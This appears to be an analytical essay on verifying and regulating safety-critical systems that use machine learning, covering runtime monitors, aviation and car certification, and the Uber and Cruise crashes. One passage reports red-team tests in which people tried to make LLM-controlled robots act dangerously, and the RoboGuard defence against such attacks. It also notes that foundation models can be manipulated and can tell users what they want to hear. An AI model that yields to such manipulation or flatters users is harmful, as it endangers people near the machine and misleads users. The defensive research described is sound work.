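Suppose the car's monitor gets the distance to the nearest person from the learned detector. When the detector misses someone, the monitor receives no distance and doesn't intervene. Even if engineers have proved that the car always stops in time, the proof covers only people the detector finds, and it doesn't change the detector's 3 per cent miss rate.

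Engineers could instead give the monitor its own lidar and make it react to any solid object in the road. Measuring the distance to an object is much simpler than recognising a person, and this monitor could stop the car for a scooter rider the detector had never learned to recognise. It might also stop for a drifting plastic bag. Engineers could add the detector's uncertainty as a trigger, but a detector can report low uncertainty when it is wrong. Nesti and colleagues leave monitors of this kind to future work.

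Moving objects are harder. Suppose a child stands 2 metres to the side of the car's path and can run at 3 m/s, so she could be in front of the car in two thirds of a second. To be certain that the front of the car won't hit her, the car must always be able either to get past her first or to stop before reaching her. With a half-second reaction time and braking at 7 m/s², this requires:

0.5 × speed + speed² ÷ 14 ≤ 2/3 × speed

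The highest speed that satisfies this is 2.3 m/s, or about 8 km/h. A monitor that allowed for everything the child might do would make the car crawl past every pavement with people on it. To let the car drive at a normal speed, engineers have to assume that the child probably won't run out. The monitor's guarantee then depends on an estimate of that probability, which is likely to come from a learned system.

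The monitor's assumptions about the car can also be wrong. Suppose the road is wet and the brakes slow the car at only 3.5 m/s² instead of 7. If the car starts to brake 14 metres from the person, at 14 m/s, it will hit him at almost 10 m/s, or about 36 km/h. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a large difference between the model and the real system invalidates the guarantee. One remedy is to assume the worst plausible braking, but the car would then have to start braking 28 metres away even on a dry road.

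A faulty monitor can even cause the accident it was designed to prevent. If the F-16's navigation sensors failed, for example, the system might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, so the designers added checks on the hardware and software it relies on. A complete estimate of the car's accident rate would also have to include the rate of needless interventions, multiplied by the chance that each one causes harm.

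### When there is nothing safe to fall back on

A car can usually stop as a fallback, but an aeroplane can't stop in mid-air, so Hobbs and colleagues describe fallbacks in which it circles in a safe area. This only postpones the problem, because the aircraft has to land before it runs out of fuel. Even a car has no good fallback on a level crossing or in the fast lane of a motorway, where stopping may be the most dangerous thing it can do.

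If something goes wrong, a radiation therapy machine can switch off its beam, but a ventilator has to keep the patient breathing. A surgical robot that stops halfway through a cut may need a surgeon to take over within seconds. The National Academies note that developers of surgical robots usually handle safety by requiring or encouraging expert supervision. They also cite evidence that human monitoring breaks down as tasks become more complex and one person has to supervise more robots.

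The simplex architecture also suits control better than perception. Engineers can write a crude controller that brings a car to a stop, but they don't have a crude, verified detector that finds pedestrians. If they had a good enough one, they might not need the learned detector. The fallback for perception is therefore usually a change in behaviour, such as driving more slowly or refusing to drive in fog. This can reduce the harm from poor perception, but the car must detect the conditions in time.

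### One model for perception, planning and control

In a conventional automated car, one component finds people, another plans a path and a third operates the brakes. Engineers can inspect the information that passes between these components. A *vision-language-action model* replaces much of this chain with a single foundation model that converts camera images and instructions into movements. A monitor may then have no separate list of detected people to compare with the planned path.

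The National Academies think the versatility of foundation models could help where conditions vary, and that the models' broad knowledge could make it easier for people to work with machines. The models can also translate a requirement written in ordinary language into a formal specification. But the models and their training data are so large that tracing and explaining their outputs has been "virtually impossible." Those outputs can include invented facts or simply match what users want to hear, and people can manipulate the models. The Academies conclude that such models fall short of safety standards, and they don't expect existing verification methods to solve the problem.

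Developers have nevertheless started to use them in physical machines. In 2025, Google DeepMind introduced Gemini Robotics, a family of models for controlling robots, and said developers could connect its reasoning model to each robot's own low-level safety controllers. In January 2026, Nvidia released Alpamayo 1, which produces a driving path from video and gives written reasons for it. Nvidia intends it mainly as a teacher for smaller models that run in cars. For the Mercedes-Benz CLA, Nvidia described a learned system that drives the car and a conventional system that runs alongside it to provide safety guardrails.

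So these companies are pairing learned models with conventional safety controls, much as in the simplex architecture. But a description of the design doesn't show how often the safety layer catches an error, or how many errors it shares with the learned model. Written reasons are also weak evidence of safety because, as the National Academies point out, a robot whose behaviour people can understand isn't necessarily safe.

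For some hazards, runtime assurance should work as well with a foundation model as with any other controller. The barrier function for the braking car needs only the requested acceleration, the speed and the distance to the person, however many networks produced the request. The distance has to come from a source outside the model, because a model that overlooks the person will also plan a path through him. A good separate planner might have slowed down for an unexplained radar signal, but in a single model the errors in perception and planning have a common cause.

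*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* proposes that a foundation model should control the machine only while a monitor permits it, and that a verified safe controller should take over otherwise. *GURU* applies the same pattern at several levels of a system. Its learned agents make proposals, and explicit rules determine whether the system uses them or a validated conventional program. Both designs constrain a learned model without requiring anyone to verify it.

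Other hazards depend on which objects and people are involved. A household robot might put a towel on a hot stove or hand a bottle of bleach to a child. A limit on speed or distance wouldn't prevent either, because the robot would be moving slowly and touching nobody. Engineers could write a rule against giving dangerous substances to children, but the safeguard would have to recognise both the substance and the child.

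*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to solve this problem with a system called RoboGuard. (Pappas, who chaired the National Academies' committee, is a co-author.) RoboGuard starts with general safety rules written by people. A language model, shielded from malicious instructions, works out what the rules mean in the robot's current surroundings and expresses the result in formal logic. A conventional algorithm then compares the robot's plan with these constraints and changes the plan if necessary. In tests where people tried to make the robot behave dangerously, RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from about 92 per cent to less than 3 per cent, without making the robot worse at safe tasks.

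This is at least a thirtyfold improvement, on tests that were meant to be harsh. The remaining 3 per cent is a share of deliberate attacks, so it isn't an estimate of accidents in ordinary use. But the formal part of the method guarantees only that the plan obeys the constraints, which another language model wrote from a description of the surroundings that could be wrong. If the robot has mistaken the bleach for lemonade, a plan to give it to the child may satisfy every constraint.

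## What rules would certify such a system?

As of October 2026, no aviation regulator had a settled method for certifying a learned component whose failure could destroy an airliner. The industry's first standard for learned components in aircraft is a draft that excludes the most critical functions. American carmakers, by contrast, certify their own vehicles and can sell a car with a learned pedestrian detector without anyone's approval. The National Academies want manufacturers to show that a system is safe enough before it goes into broad use. Aviation already works this way, but American carmakers would have to change a great deal to do the same. People in both industries still disagree about what evidence would be enough.

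### Rules for AI and rules for aircraft

The National Academies distinguish *horizontal* rules, which apply to AI in every sector, from *vertical* rules, which apply to one sector whatever technology it uses. The European Union's AI Act is horizontal, and US motor vehicle safety standards are vertical.

Horizontal rules, such as the AI Act, can conflict with vertical rules for a particular sector when different people write them. The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which makes sense for software that screens job applicants, but an emergency brake has to act before a driver could approve anything. The Act also classes a system as either "high-risk" or not, while safety engineers treat risk as a quantity, so a company could end up writing two risk assessments for the same brake. But with vertical rules alone, each sector would have to work out for itself how to judge training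 data. The National Academies therefore call it essential to harmonise the two, and they expect horizontal rules to strongly influence future sector standards.

The EU has partly done this by dividing products into two groups. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products such as medical devices and toys. For motor vehicles, civil aviation and rail, the EU mostly relies on each sector's own legislation to incorporate those requirements.

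In 2026 the EU also postponed these requirements to allow time for the supporting standards. Matheson's *EU Parliament Approves Amendments To The AI Act* (2026) reports that Parliament passed the amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council gave final approval by the end of that month. The changes took effect on 27 July. The table shows how they affect the kinds of system that the National Academies discuss.

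| System in the EU | Source of its AI requirements | Starting date |
|---|---|---|
| Safety component of a power grid | AI Act, as critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety component of a medical robot | AI Act, alongside medical device law | 2 August 2028 |
| Factory robot | Mainly machinery law, after a carve-out in the Omnibus | Machinery Regulation applies from January 2027 |
| Car or aircraft | Vehicle or aviation law, once it incorporates them | No single date |

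The original dates for the first two rows were August 2026 and August 2027. The Act mostly does not apply directly to the braking car, even though the car seems an obvious case for a law on high-risk AI.

### What the chapter on rules gets wrong

Some of the instruments the National Academies describe had changed before the report came out. They present the EU's AI Liability Directive as a proposal, but the European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. The directive would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to obtain evidence and sue. A separate product liability directive, which member states must apply from December 2026, treats software as a product.

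The National Academies also list NIST's AI Safety Institute among the important efforts on standards. The US government renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and shifted its emphasis. The National Academies call NIST's work under President Biden's executive order on AI a key driver of future standards, although they note a few pages earlier that the Trump administration rescinded that order.

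Two smaller errors could send a reader to the wrong document. The text numbers the EU's Machinery Regulation 2023/2030, while the footnote correctly gives 2023/1230. The committee also lists the railway software standard EN 50128, which EN 50716 succeeded in 2023. None of this undermines the case for harmonising rules, but the American half of the horizontal approach is much weaker than the chapter implies.

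### When the regulator first sees the design

The National Academies write that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US civil aviation, generally gets involved early in the development of a safety system, while the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) more often gets involved near the end. This understates the difference, because US carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal standards, and NHTSA doesn't approve designs before sale. The agency can test cars it has bought, investigate defects and order recalls.

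A company that wants an aircraft to find the runway with a camera and a trained neural network needs the FAA's approval, so it can agree with the FAA at the start on what evidence to collect. If the FAA wants images of wet runways at night, the company can still plan flights to collect them. A carmaker that discovers a similar gap in its data after a recall investigation may already have a million cars on the road. It can often correct the software remotely, but by then the public has been exposed to the fault.

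Early involvement also has a drawback. The FAA explains in its July 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* that it agrees on criteria with each company through project-specific "issue papers". This is flexible, but the FAA admits that uncertainty about which methods it will accept discourages companies from bringing products to market.

### Why a network cannot pass an aircraft software audit

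Under DO-178C, the aviation software standard, engineers turn the aircraft's needs into software requirements, then into low-level requirements detailed enough to program from, and then into code. They have to trace the links in both directions, so an auditor should be able to pick a requirement and find the code that implements it, or pick a line of code and find out why it is there. Engineers can't trace several of these links in a trained network.

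| What DO-178C expects for critical software | What happens with the runway network |
|---|---|
| Low-level requirements that trace to higher ones | Nobody writes them, because training sets the parameters instead |
| Source code that traces to low-level requirements | The code traces to the network's design, but its parameters trace to nothing |
| Tests that cover every requirement | Engineers can test the top-level requirements, but there are no lower ones to test |
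| Tests that together exercise the code's structure | One photograph runs nearly every line |

The last row is the oddest because the network appears to pass. The program mostly repeats the same few steps: multiply, add, and replace negative numbers with zero. A single picture of a runway could therefore be enough to run almost every statement. In conventional software, checking that every statement runs helps expose code that no requirement explains. But a network's unexplained behaviour, such as a tendency to mistake a straight motorway for a runway, comes from its parameters, and running every line doesn't reveal it.

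The FAA reaches the same conclusion about traceability. It adds that engineers may be unable to analyse the effects of a network's failures because they may have no way to identify its abnormal behaviour in advance. The FAA nevertheless expects its existing regulations to be adequate for learned components that don't change in service. These regulations require a system to perform its intended function without creating an unacceptable hazard, and they don't mention code. But the industry lacks an accepted way to show that a network complies with them.

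With NASA, the FAA is exploring an alternative called the *Overarching Properties*. A developer would argue for three properties:

- *Intent*: the behaviour that the engineers defined is the behaviour people need.
- *Correctness*: the system behaves as defined in all foreseeable conditions.
- *Innocuity*: anything in the system beyond the defined behaviour does no unacceptable harm.

The FAA considers innocuity the largest challenge for AI. Engineers can find and delete an unnecessary function in ordinary software, but in a neural network the same parameters that detect runways may also react to motorways, so nobody can separate the unwanted part.

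### What aviation will accept so far

The industry's proposed rules are in ARP6983/ED-324, a joint draft from two standards organisations, SAE International and EUROCAE. Their committee began in 2019, and SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) set out what a new standard would need. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, describes a draft that treats one or more models, plus the processing of their data, as a single unit. System-level requirements determine the performance and data quality this unit needs, and everything above it follows existing aviation standards.

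The first edition covers only supervised learning, and only models that stop learning before they enter service, so it would exclude a controller trained by reinforcement learning. It also leaves out security and human factors. Most importantly, the committee drafting the standard has limited it to design assurance level C and below, putting the most critical functions aside for now. Aviation engineers grade software from A, the most severe, to E according to the worst effect of its failure, and level C corresponds to a "major" failure. On a large aircraft, the usual limit for such a failure is 10⁻⁵ per hour, while the National Academies' benchmark of 10⁻⁹ belongs to level A.

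On many small aircraft, however, even a function whose failure would be catastrophic may need only level C, according to EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). For small drones, the FAA suggests that level D may be enough for systems that could cause a loss of control. Learned components will probably reach life-and-death functions on small aircraft well before they do on airliners.

In the presentation, the committee describes a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, but it also equates safety with meeting performance thresholds and accepting some errors. If the threshold allows a runway network to miss 3 per cent of runways, a network that misses that many is still "correct". The important decisions are then who sets the threshold and how the rest of the aircraft handles the misses.

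Publication has taken longer than planned. SAE's first ballot, which ended in April 2025, produced about 1,800 comments. As of August 2025, the target was June 2026. EUROCAE's annual report gives the third quarter of 2026, but the working group's web page, *WG-114*, still lists a draft with a target of 31 December. A second edition is to cover more techniques, including reinforcement learning.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing the corresponding regulation. On 10 November 2025 it published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, which EASA describes as a set of detailed specifications that respond to the AI Act's high-risk requirements. This is harmonisation of the kind the National Academies want, with a sector regulator translating a horizontal law into terms its engineers can use. In EASA (2026), a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, the agency sorts AI by how much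 it leaves to people:

| EASA level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information with no link to decisions |
| 1 | Assists a person who decides |
| 2 | Acts or decides under human oversight |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time |

The November proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. Comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not published its responses. A second proposal will adapt the general framework to individual areas of aviation. EASA's newest guidance, a draft from June 2026, also covers level 3 and reinforcement learning, but it is not yet law.

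The FAA has moved more slowly towards general rules and relies more on experience with individual projects. It separates *learned* AI, which stays fixed after training, from *learning* AI, which keeps changing in flight, and treats learning AI as a research topic. In 2024 it thought regulators might agree on methods for highly critical learned AI in three to five years, or 2027 at the earliest. It planned to publish papers on specific uses in early 2026 but gave no date for the formal guidance that would follow.

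The FAA is also studying runtime assurance, and asks why a backup controller that can guarantee safety shouldn't be used all the time. The braking car needs its learned controller because the backup can only stop the car. The question is harder to answer for an aircraft, because a backup that can fly and land safely may make the learned controller unnecessary.

### Safety cases for cars

Carmakers have newer technical guidance than aircraft makers, but fewer people can enforce it. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends to AI the two road vehicle standards that cover faults and performance limits. Under it, developers derive safety requirements for the learned component from those for the vehicle, specify and check the data, test the result, and assemble an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The document is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster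 than a full standard. It describes a process but doesn't set a limit on how many pedestrians a detector may miss.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, sets more requirements for the argument. Developers must write a safety case that addresses long lists of hazards and weaknesses, so they can't leave out a difficult subject without justifying the omission. The standard also requires independent assessment and measurements after release to check whether the argument's assumptions hold. Like ISO/PAS 8800, it sets no pass mark, and US law doesn't require anyone to follow it.

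Outside the US, many countries approve a type of vehicle before its maker can sell it, often under rules from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). The National Academies use one of these rules, Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping, to illustrate a driving test for machines. A vehicle must handle set scenarios, such as another car cutting in. The regulation took effect in 2021 for speeds up to 60 km/h on motorway-type roads, and UNECE later raised the limit to 130 km/h. UNECE has also been drafting a broader regulation on automated driving that combines tests with a safety case, an audit of the maker's safety management, and monitoring of vehicles in use. It aimed to adopt this regulation by mid-2026.

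In 2024 NHTSA issued a rule for a system very like the braking car. It would require new light vehicles to brake automatically for pedestrians, in daylight and in the dark, with September 2029 as the original deadline for most makers. Engineers drive the car at a dummy on a track, and the car must not hit it. The rule sensibly doesn't restrict how the detector works, but a track test can miss infrequent failures. If a car passes 60 independent runs without contact, the rule of three supports a failure rate below 5 per cent, so a detector that misses 3 per cent of people could plausibly pass.

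No federal standard tests how well self-driving cars drive. The Department of Transportation's April 2025 framework is meant to remove barriers to automated vehicles while keeping safety a priority, and NHTSA has worked to speed up exemptions for cars that lack conventional controls. Each exemption covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year. Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving, though it eased those requirements in 2025. This approach is close to the one the National Academies want to move away from, in which investigation follows an accident.

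### Machines and power grids

The basic functional safety standard gives little help with AI, so ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies, published a technical report in January 2024. ISO/IEC TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop Class I with existing safety standards. Class II doesn't completely fit those standards, but other methods can show that it has the properties it needs. For Class III, no such methods are known. The report also considers how a system uses the AI, because a network that decides when to stop a robot arm needs far stronger evidence than one that helps an engineer write test cases.

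The classification is useful, but a factory owner would still have to decide whether a network that spots workers belongs in Class II or III, and the evidence on verification and testing leaves that open to dispute. A technical report also contains no requirements, which the successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is supposed to supply. It was a draft when the committee wrote, and the National Academies expect it to become a foundation for standards on vehicles, machinery and industrial processes.

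The EU's Machinery Regulation is already law and applies from January 2027. It requires an independent body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". That phrase fits a robot that keeps learning in the factory better than one that stopped learning before it was sold. If authorities apply it only to machines that keep learning, the requirement won't cover most of the learned components that the National Academies worry about.

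Grid operators have mainly had advice rather than binding rules. In December 2025 the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, with partners in other countries, published principles for using AI in industrial control systems, including those of power companies. The agencies advise operators to keep people responsible for decisions and to make sure that a plant can keep running safely if the AI fails. This advice suits an AI that recommends actions to a control room better than it suits protection equipment, which has to disconnect a faulty line in a fraction of a second. In the EU, the AI Act will add binding requirements, but only for AI that serves as a safety component of the electricity supply. A program that forecasts demand to set prices wouldn't normally count.

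### Should proof come before broad use?

The National Academies want a change of mindset, in which manufacturers "demonstrate and/or prove" sufficient safety before broad use. They propose gathering evidence through a driving test under varied light and weather, special test sites, and accurate computer models of both the system and its surroundings. Experts would keep changing the scenarios so that developers couldn't tune their systems to pass.

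A common objection is that delay costs lives if human drivers are worse. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *The Enemy of Good*, compared a policy of allowing automated cars once they are 10 per cent safer than the average driver with one of waiting until they are 75 or 90 per cent safer. The earlier release saved more lives in nearly every scenario, and in some of them the difference over several decades reached hundreds of thousands. The effect is easy to see in a single year. About 39,000 people died on US roads in 2024. If automated cars did a tenth of the driving and caused 20 per cent fewer deaths:

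39,000 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 780 lives saved a year

This is a strong argument against demanding near perfection, but Kalra and Groves assume that the first cars are somewhat safer than human drivers. If the cars in the example caused 20 per cent more deaths, the same calculation would give 780 extra deaths. Someone still has to find out whether the cars are safer, so the argument supports a lower threshold rather than no threshold.

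The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government's safety principles to aim for self-driving cars that are at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This standard is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who drive drunk or fall asleep. The government must also authorise a car before it can legally drive itself.

There is no accepted standard for proving that a safety-critical system that uses machine learning is safe enough. Testing can't show very low failure rates in a reasonable time, formal verification can't yet handle conditions such as rain, and UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, leaves assessors to judge how strong a safety case is. A strict rule could also prevent developers from deploying a system, because some of the evidence they need comes only from its use.

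The word "broad" offers a way out. Suppose a city allows 100 driverless cars, each driving ten hours a day:

100 × 10 × 365 = 365,000 hours a year

At the present US death rate, that means about 0.15 deaths a year, or about 1.5 if the cars were ten times as dangerous as ordinary traffic. A small release therefore limits the harm from a bad design, but a year without a death wouldn't rule one out. The developer could claim with 95 per cent confidence only that the death rate is below about 8 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, 20 times the current rate. The regulator would have to rely on injuries, near misses and the safety case before allowing more cars. A regulator could reasonably demand this evidence at each step, although it isn't proof. The FAA's plan to begin with less critical functions follows similar reasoning.

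Regulators may also lack the expertise to judge such evidence. The FAA acknowledges that it can't rely on its conventional aviation experience. By 2024 it had hired a chief adviser on AI and several certification specialists, and it planned training for other staff. EASA suggests that authorities ask for documents, test results and audit access, and use independent assessment where they can't review something themselves. The National Academies want officials to learn more about AI too. Outside assessors can help, but regulators still need competent staff, because a regulator that can't follow a company's technical argument has little choice but to trust the company. The FAA already delegates much certification work to manufacturers' own employees, though Congress tightened control over that practice in 2020 after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed.

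### Review boards and near misses

The National Academies also propose something like an *institutional review board*, the committee that must approve most US research on human subjects. The board weighs the risks and safeguards in the researchers' plan, then reviews the study again while it is under way. A company would have to go through a similar review before testing cars on public streets, and its engineers might have to complete safety training.

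Review by a board would make developers explain the risks to outsiders before creating them, which would be useful even without a numerical standard of proof. But unlike a patient in a drug trial, who can usually read about the dangers and refuse, a pedestrian can't opt out of an experiment on her street. The board would have to represent her interests, perhaps through the city. It would also have to be independent of the developer. Many research institutions run their own boards, but a carmaker's own board would have an obvious conflict of interest. The National Academies don't specify who would appoint the members or what would happen if a board refused approval.

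The National Academies are more concrete about incidents. They propose a publicly funded, independent body that would receive reports of crashes and near misses caused by a system misinterpreting its surroundings. It would analyse the causes, publish safety results as governments publish crash test results, and help keep the test scenarios up to date. The National Academies compare this with the FAA's processes, but aviation divides the work among several agencies. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents separately from the regulator, and NASA has collected confidential near-miss reports since 1976, partly because pilots are more willing to confide in an agency that can't punish them.

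A similar arrangement for cars would need a definition of a near miss. The body might count any moment when a car had to brake harder than 5 m/s² to avoid a person. That would catch late detections but not people the detector missed entirely, because the car would have had no reason to brake. The investigators would need raw recordings from a random sample of ordinary driving as well as from the incidents that companies notice. Companies may resist sharing them, since the recordings are valuable to competitors and to people who sue.

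### A new network every month

Conventional rules are written for certified designs that rarely change, but developers retrain neural networks often. The National Academies want existing controls on software updates expanded to account for this retraining. The FAA holds that every new version of a learned component needs its own safety assurance, so the time assurance takes limits how often a developer can release new versions.

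Developers cannot repeat all the evidence for every release. Even a thousand test cars running nonstop would need ten months to show that they match the current death rate on US roads, so with monthly releases, each version would be replaced before its testing was finished.

In medicine, a *predetermined change control plan* partly solves this problem by letting the US Food and Drug Administration approve certain future changes in advance. For a pneumonia detector, the plan might allow the company to retrain on images from new scanners and release the new version without another application, provided that it still finds at least 90 per cent of cases in a fixed test set and gets no worse for any group of patients. A change outside the plan, such as detecting tumours, would generally need a new review. UNECE's Regulation 156 requires carmakers to have a controlled process for updates and to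 check whether each one affects the vehicle's approval.

Developers can also compare versions. If an old and a new pedestrian detector agree on 99.9 per cent of 10 million recorded images, people need to review only the 10,000 on which the detectors disagree to see where the update improves detection and where it makes it worse. The comparison won't reveal errors that both versions share, but the update didn't introduce those. It also covers only recorded conditions, so a developer would still need some new test drives.

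The EU's transitional rule could discourage updates. According to Mondaq, the high-risk requirements apply to systems already in service only if their designs change significantly after the starting date. If retraining counts as a significant change, the owner of an old medical robot has a reason not to retrain it, even when newer data would make it safer. If retraining doesn't count, a company could change the robot's behaviour completely over several years without meeting the new requirements.

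The National Academies want authorities to enforce upgrades that remove the cause of an incident, but the pressure to upgrade quickly conflicts with careful testing of each version. When a car hits someone in fog, the public wants a fix within days, yet a network retrained in a hurry may get worse in daylight. A regulator can allow time for testing by first banning the cars from driving in fog. The ban can take effect immediately because it doesn't change the network, and the regulator can lift it once the new version passes its tests.

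## What does the record of deployed systems show?

Waymo's driverless taxis crash much less often than human drivers, although they depend on the kind of learned components that the National Academies consider too unreliable. The two accidents that helped end Uber's and Cruise's programmes had at least as much to do with how those companies built and ran the rest of the system as with errors in perception. Nearly all the public evidence comes from cars. In aircraft and power grids, learned components mostly advise people, and much less is known about how they fail.

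### Six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The timeline below comes from the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

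| Seconds before impact | The system's label for Herzberg | Its prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown | Alternately standing still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
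| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's way |

The system detected her from more than 100 metres away and tracked her until the crash. But whenever its label for her changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it had no evidence that she was moving. It treated her as stationary or predicted that she would follow the lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. It could have predicted that a pedestrian would cross there, but only if it had kept labelling her a pedestrian, which it never did.

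Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so in an emergency the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard. It didn't warn the operator during that second. Afterwards, it would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually. It sounded the alert 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

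By then it was too late for the software to save her within its own limits, which capped braking at 7 m/s² and made it build up gradually. To stop in time, it had to start braking about two seconds before impact, when it had already been tracking her for more than three seconds. If it had started 1.2 seconds before impact, the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph. If it had braked at 7 m/s² immediately at that point, the impact speed would have been below 20 mph.

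The National Academies present this crash as a perception error, writing that the NTSB concluded that the car's vision system had failed to identify Herzberg and that the changing labels delayed the braking. The NTSB did report these errors, but it gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was looking at her phone, where she was streaming a television show. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and failure to counter their complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

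Uber had also disabled Volvo's automatic brake whenever Uber's system was driving. In Volvo's simulations of 20 versions of the crash, the brake prevented the car from hitting Herzberg in 17 and slowed it to below 10 mph in the other three. Fortune (2019) reports that less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car to one, and that the unit testing the cars had no standalone safety division or formal safety plan.

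The committee may have left this out because it had set aside the role of humans, but the omission changes the lesson of the crash. A better classifier would probably have helped. Uber told the NTSB that its later software would have recognised Herzberg and begun to brake more than four seconds before the impact. But she might also have been saved if the software had remembered her earlier positions, or if Uber had left Volvo's automatic braking on or kept a second operator in the car. None of these changes required research in machine learning.

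### The Cruise taxi that pulled over

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and made the taxi pull over, its usual response. The taxi dragged her 20 feet, according to Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026).

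Pulling over is a sensible fallback after most minor crashes, because a car that stays in a traffic lane may cause another one. It was dangerous here because the software was no longer tracking the person under the car. Even a simple fallback requires a way to recognise when it is safe.

Cruise recalled the software in its 950 cars. California had already suspended the company's permits, partly because officials said it had misrepresented safety information. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024. As in Tempe, managers played a large part in the outcome.

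### Why 3,000 crashes is not a crash rate

The National Academies follow their account of Tempe with a statistic: self-driving car companies have reported more than 3,000 crashes since NHTSA's reporting order of 2021. That would be 60 crashes per million miles if the cars had driven 50 million miles, but 0.3 per million if they had driven 10 billion. The federal order doesn't require companies to report their mileage. As IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains, only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. (IIHS, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, is a research organisation funded by US insurers.)

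The total also appears to mix very different technologies. Espeland (2026), in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, an NHTSA presentation, notes that the order covers Level 2 driver assistance, which a person must supervise constantly, as well as the more automated Levels 3 to 5. Waymo's cars are Level 4, meaning they drive without supervision under set conditions. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, found 1,692 records of Level 4 vehicles up to the end of 2024. The committee consulted the figures four months later, so a total above 3,000 almost certainly includes many crashes of cars with a supervising driver.

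Even the Level 4 records overstate the number of crashes, because several companies often reported the same one. Until June 2025, these companies also had to report any physical contact, including a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. Teoh and colleagues therefore narrowed the records down:

| Level 4 reports, July 2021 to December 2024 | Number |
|---|---|
| Records | 1,692 |
| Separate incidents | 977 |
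| Crashes on public roads with the automation engaged and a usable description | 736 |
| Crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police | 159 |

Without mileage data, even the direction of a trend in self-driving incidents is uncertain. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found that incident counts rose very slightly over time while incidents per mile fell, although neither trend was statistically significant.

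### Waymo and human drivers

The main peer-reviewed comparison is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, who work for Waymo. It compares Waymo's crashes over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025, with police-reported crashes by human drivers, matching the human figures to Waymo's locations, road types and vehicle type. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes that injured anyone, set off an airbag or caused a serious injury than the human benchmark.

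The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Those that caused an injury were 96 per cent rarer (95 per cent interval: 87 to 99 per cent), and those that set off an airbag were 91 per cent rarer (76 to 98 per cent). None of the 11 types of crash was significantly more common.

The matching matters because human crash rates vary widely between cities. On a December 2025 version of its safety page, Waymo put the human rate of serious-injury crashes at 0.39 per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix. If it had compared its Phoenix cars with San Francisco drivers, the human crash rate used for comparison would have been almost four times too high, making the cars look safer than they were.

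The company has since published larger totals, though not in a peer-reviewed paper. EVwire reports its claims for 220 million miles up to March 2026, which imply roughly these numbers:

| Type of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo's | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 48 | 3 | 94% |
| Airbag deployed | 370 | 67 | 82% |
| Any injury | 860 | 155 | 82% |

With only three crashes in the top row, chance alone could put the true reduction anywhere from about 82 to 99 per cent.

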